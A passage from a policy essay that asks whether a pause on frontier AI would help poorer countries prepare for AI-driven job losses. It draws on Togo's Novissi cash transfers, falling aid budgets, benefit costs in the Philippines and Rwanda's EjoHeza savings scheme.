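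The algorithm missed 53% of the poorest people it was meant to find, and people without phones got nothing. The other methods available to the government at the time, such as paying everyone in the poorest districts, would have missed 59–78%. A full household register would have done better. In a simulated national programme, a well-calibrated score based on households' characteristics and possessions missed 37% of the poorest, compared with 50% for phone data.

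Results were similar in Afghanistan, where *Poverty Mapping* (2026) found that phone data identified poor households about as well as surveys did, and that combining the two worked better still. With both, the method ranked a poor household below a better-off one 78% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. In rural Togo, the figure for phone data alone was 70%.

Phone data also goes out of date. When the model or the records were 18 months old, the share of payments going to the right people fell by 10–14%, which removes most of the advantage over choosing recipients by district. A government that built such a system during a pause would have to keep updating it.

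AI displacement raises a further problem because it makes people newly poor. J-PAL's *Mobile Phone Data Compared to Household Surveys* reports that, in a randomised trial of the rural payments, phone data did not reliably detect changes in welfare that surveys picked up. A call-centre agent dismissed last month might still call and spend like someone with a salary, so the algorithm would probably miss her. Her former employer's payroll records would identify her immediately.

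A pause would do little to slow this technique, because the algorithm dates from 2020, before ChatGPT, and did not require a large language model.

### After the emergency

Novissi's first campaign ended on 6 June 2020, after the lockdown eased, Quartz reported. It had reached 567,000 people by then. By September the total was only about 6,000 higher, and nearly all of the additional people were from one canton under a new lockdown.

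The rural phase depended on GiveDirectly, an American charity. It initially had money for roughly 57,000 of the 580,000 people in the 100 poorest cantons, according to the AEA RCT Registry's *Impacts of Targeted Covid-19 Cash Transfers in Togo*, and later paid more than 138,000. Recipients got $13 to $15.50 a month for five months. In the randomised trial, food security improved by 0.064 standard deviations and mental health by 0.072, small gains, as one would expect from small sums. Such payments would replace less than 5% of the $336 a month that a Kenyan agent serving foreign customers earns.

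Turning Novissi into a permanent scheme took much longer than building it. In June 2023 the World Bank approved a $100 million loan for a successor that would pay every household identified as extremely poor. Nationwide payments began only in December 2025, more than five years after Novissi's launch. Each household was to receive 25,000 CFA francs (about $45), roughly what Novissi had paid a woman over two months. Togo First's *Togo Begins Nationwide Cash Transfer Scheme for 700,000 Vulnerable Households* (2025) gives a budget of 3.5 billion CFA francs, enough for only 140,000 households. Togo First's later *After Lomé Launch, Togo Expands Cash Transfers Nationwide* (2025) gives the figure as nearly 700,000 people, which fits the budget if a household has about five members.

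Some of the delay came from weak institutions. When the World Bank assessed the three agencies that would run the scheme, two had no board of directors or procurement body, and the third had no qualified public accountant. The national audit office could not yet audit the programme, so the plan was to hire a private firm for the first two years and have government auditors learn from it. Such gaps take time to fill even when funding is available. The Bank planned to release its loan in stages, with $8.6 million in the first year of payments and the last $2 million in 2029, according to its *Togo Social Assistance Transformation for Resilience Program* (2023).

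Money was also short. The programme will cost $242 million, or about $44 million a year, and Togo has to find $142 million of the total itself. In 2022 its budget deficit was 8.3% of GDP. *Lessons from Togo on using technology to improve lives* (Cheney, 2023) reports that the government hopes to reach the 1.8 million people in extreme poverty. If half of them are adults, paying each adult $20 a month would cost $216 million a year, about five times what the programme plans to spend.

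Togo needed both time and money to build a nationwide scheme. It had the time, since frontier AI did not interrupt anything between 2020 and 2025, but it still had no such scheme until the end of that period.

### Less aid each year

The poorest countries would have to prepare with less foreign help. Official development assistance (ODA), or aid from governments, fell from $214.6 billion in 2024 to $174.3 billion in 2025 (OECD, 2026). After inflation, that was a drop of 23.1%, the largest on record. The United States accounted for about 70% of the drop.

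OECD's *ODA projections for 2026 and the near-term* (2026) forecasts that aid will fall by a further 6.9% in 2026, to $152 billion, measured as net payments in 2024 prices. Direct aid to sub-Saharan Africa would fall by 11.6%. By 2028, total aid would be 9.9% lower than in 2025. If donors kept giving the same share of national income, it would be 4.4% higher than in 2025, a difference of about $23 billion a year between the two scenarios.

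Even this may be too hopeful. Devpolicy's *The confederacy of cutters* notes that the OECD's 2025 projection, made by a similar method, was about $19 billion too high for that year. Fewer donors have reported their plans for 2027 and 2028, and the OECD mostly assumes that aid from the others will keep pace with national income.

The cuts also affect the services that AI is supposed to improve. The OECD projects that aid for education will fall by 22% between 2024 and 2026, and aid for health by 29–46%. Malawi, which gets about 60% of its health spending from abroad, would lose half its health aid. Clinics that can no longer pay their nurses would get little use from an AI assistant, even one that costs four cents a patient.

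Poorer governments can't easily make up the difference. Billions of people live in countries that spend more on debt interest than on health or education (Otterstedt and De Fraia, 2026, *Aid is shrinking*), and the AI boom may be adding a little to their borrowing costs. The World Bank suggests redirecting some of the subsidies for fossil fuels, farming and fishing, which it puts at 8% of world GDP. Much of that figure is probably the unpaid cost of pollution, not cash that a finance ministry could spend on benefits. Cutting the cash subsidies would raise fuel or food prices for some of the people the benefits are meant to help.

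A three-year pause beginning in 2027 would therefore coincide with some of the lowest aid budgets in over a decade. The pause might reduce those budgets further if it slowed growth in donor countries and they kept giving the same share of their income.

### Electricity and records

Many rural schools in sub-Saharan Africa lack reliable electricity, and a three-year pause starting in 2027 could give some of them time to get it. Under Mission 300, the World Bank and its partners aim to bring energy access to 300 million people in the region by 2030, the year the pause would end. If they succeed, more schools and clinics could use the AI systems released afterward.

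But a pause would not make the power lines more useful or get them built any faster. The main threat to them is financial, since the OECD expects aid for energy to fall by 23% between 2024 and 2026. Connecting a household also doesn't guarantee that the local school gets reliable power.

The same is true of preparing governments to use AI. Low- and middle-income countries surveyed by the World Bank most often reported data, budgets and skilled staff as barriers. The Bank advises agencies that still work partly on paper to start with ready-made tools for tasks such as translation rather than build their own models. It also warns that AI has running costs. A ministry that buys a system but has no permanent team to maintain it may have to pay again to repair it.

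Singapore's experience suggests that a pause could make some preparation more expensive. A government-backed project there began by training language models for Southeast Asian languages from scratch. When better open models appeared, it switched to adapting them, which suited its data, staff and budget better. Poorer governments that wanted a model in their own languages could also adapt open models, as long as better ones kept appearing.

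### What a benefit would cost the Philippines

Money looks like less of an obstacle for a country that exports services. If the Philippines paid every dismissed outsourcing worker 30% of previous pay for a year, the average payment would be $2,340, based on an average salary of $7,800. The country's GDP was about $470 billion in 2023, judging by the industry's revenue and its share of GDP. Assuming taxes bring in 15% of GDP, the government collects about $70 billion a year.

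| Jobs lost in one year | Cost of the benefit | Share of tax revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 55,000, the yearly loss implied by the industry's low scenario | $130 million | 0.2% |
| 190,000, a tenth of the industry | $445 million | 0.6% |
| 475,000, a quarter of the industry | $1.1 billion | 1.6% |

The benefit would cost about 0.24% of GDP even in the worst case, roughly the world average for spending on labour-market programmes. This estimate leaves out the income tax that dismissed workers would stop paying, and the income that shopkeepers and drivers would lose when those workers spent less. But a government that wanted to provide the benefit could probably afford it.

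The Philippines could also build up the money in advance. A levy of 1% on the pay of 1.9 million workers would raise $148 million a year, and three years of it would cover the benefit for a tenth of the workforce. Extra time would help here, because a fund set up after dismissals start would begin empty and have fewer people paying in. Chile already combines individual unemployment accounts with a shared fund for workers whose own savings run out. However, the Philippines could have started such a levy in 2023 and could start one now without a pause.

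Rules for expanding benefits could also make the date of automation less important. The World Bank recommends benefits that expand automatically when a warning sign appears, such as a sharp rise in claims from one occupation. Programmes in the Sahel, the dry region south of the Sahara, already do this for climate shocks. A government with such a trigger doesn't have to guess when the next model will arrive or which jobs it will affect.

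Call-centre workers are easier to protect than most workers because their employers already have them on a payroll. Reaching the informal workers who depend on call-centre workers' spending takes longer.

### Enrolling informal workers

Rwanda's EjoHeza is a useful guide to how long it takes to enrol people in a voluntary savings scheme. Workers save by phone, with no minimum contribution, and keep the same account when they change jobs. The government pays the running costs. The scheme started in 2017 and took five years to reach 3 million savers, an average of 600,000 a year, in a country of about 14 million people.

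| | Savers | Share of population |
|---|---|---|
| After five years | 3.0 million | 21% |
| Three more years at the same pace | 4.8 million | 34% |
| Three more years at double the pace | 6.6 million | 47% |

At the past pace, three extra years would add 1.8 million people to EjoHeza, and doubling the pace would add another 1.8 million. Growth would probably slow as the scheme ran out of people who were easy to enrol. These figures also don't measure how much people have saved. EjoHeza is for long-term saving, so it would do little for someone who lost her job this month, though the government could use the same accounts to pay her a benefit.

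Money can speed up the growth of social registers. During the second phase of a World Bank programme in the Sahel, registers in the countries it supports grew from 1.66 million households to more than 4.2 million, according to a World Bank summary. The share of poor households on them rose from 39% to 79%. The programme allocated $175.7 million to country projects in that phase, on top of $1.13 billion from the Bank's fund for the poorest countries. That is good progress in a region with several armed conflicts, but it took a lot of outside money, and the OECD expects aid to the Sahel to fall by 36% between 2024 and 2026.

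Extra years would most help a country that already has a growing social protection scheme and a secure budget for it. Rwanda could enrol many more people in three years. A country that has not started would need to hire accountants and pass laws, as Togo did, and this would take up much of a pause.

### Paying people instead of delaying

Sharing the gains from AI across borders would in principle be better than slowing AI. In the earlier example, the employer could cover the clerk's losses and still come out ahead, while a delay loses that surplus.

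If a clerk in Manila loses work from an employer in Ohio, nobody can make the employer pay for retraining. The World Bank suggests that large firms that gain from AI should pay fees towards retraining, but a Philippine fee would fall on firms in the Philippines, and much of the gain is abroad.

Supporting displaced service workers would cost little compared with what the industry spends. A 1% levy on the AI spending of the five largest cloud companies would raise about $5 billion a year, three times the annual pay of 190,000 Filipino workers. The levy would do much less as general support for poorer countries. Aid fell by $40 billion last year, and the levy would replace about an eighth of that. Shared among the 1.6 billion workers without social protection, it would provide about $3 each a year.

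Actual commitments are much smaller. The UN's proposed $3 billion AI fund is still a request, the New Delhi charter is voluntary, and neither would pay benefits to anyone who lost a job. Aid is still the main way rich countries share income with poorer ones, and it fell from 0.34% of donors' national income to 0.26% in a single year.

That record is a reason to doubt promises of compensation, and it supports the case for delay more than anything in Togo or Rwanda does. American voters who would never agree to pay the clerk might still support a tax on automation to protect their own jobs, and the tax would also protect hers.
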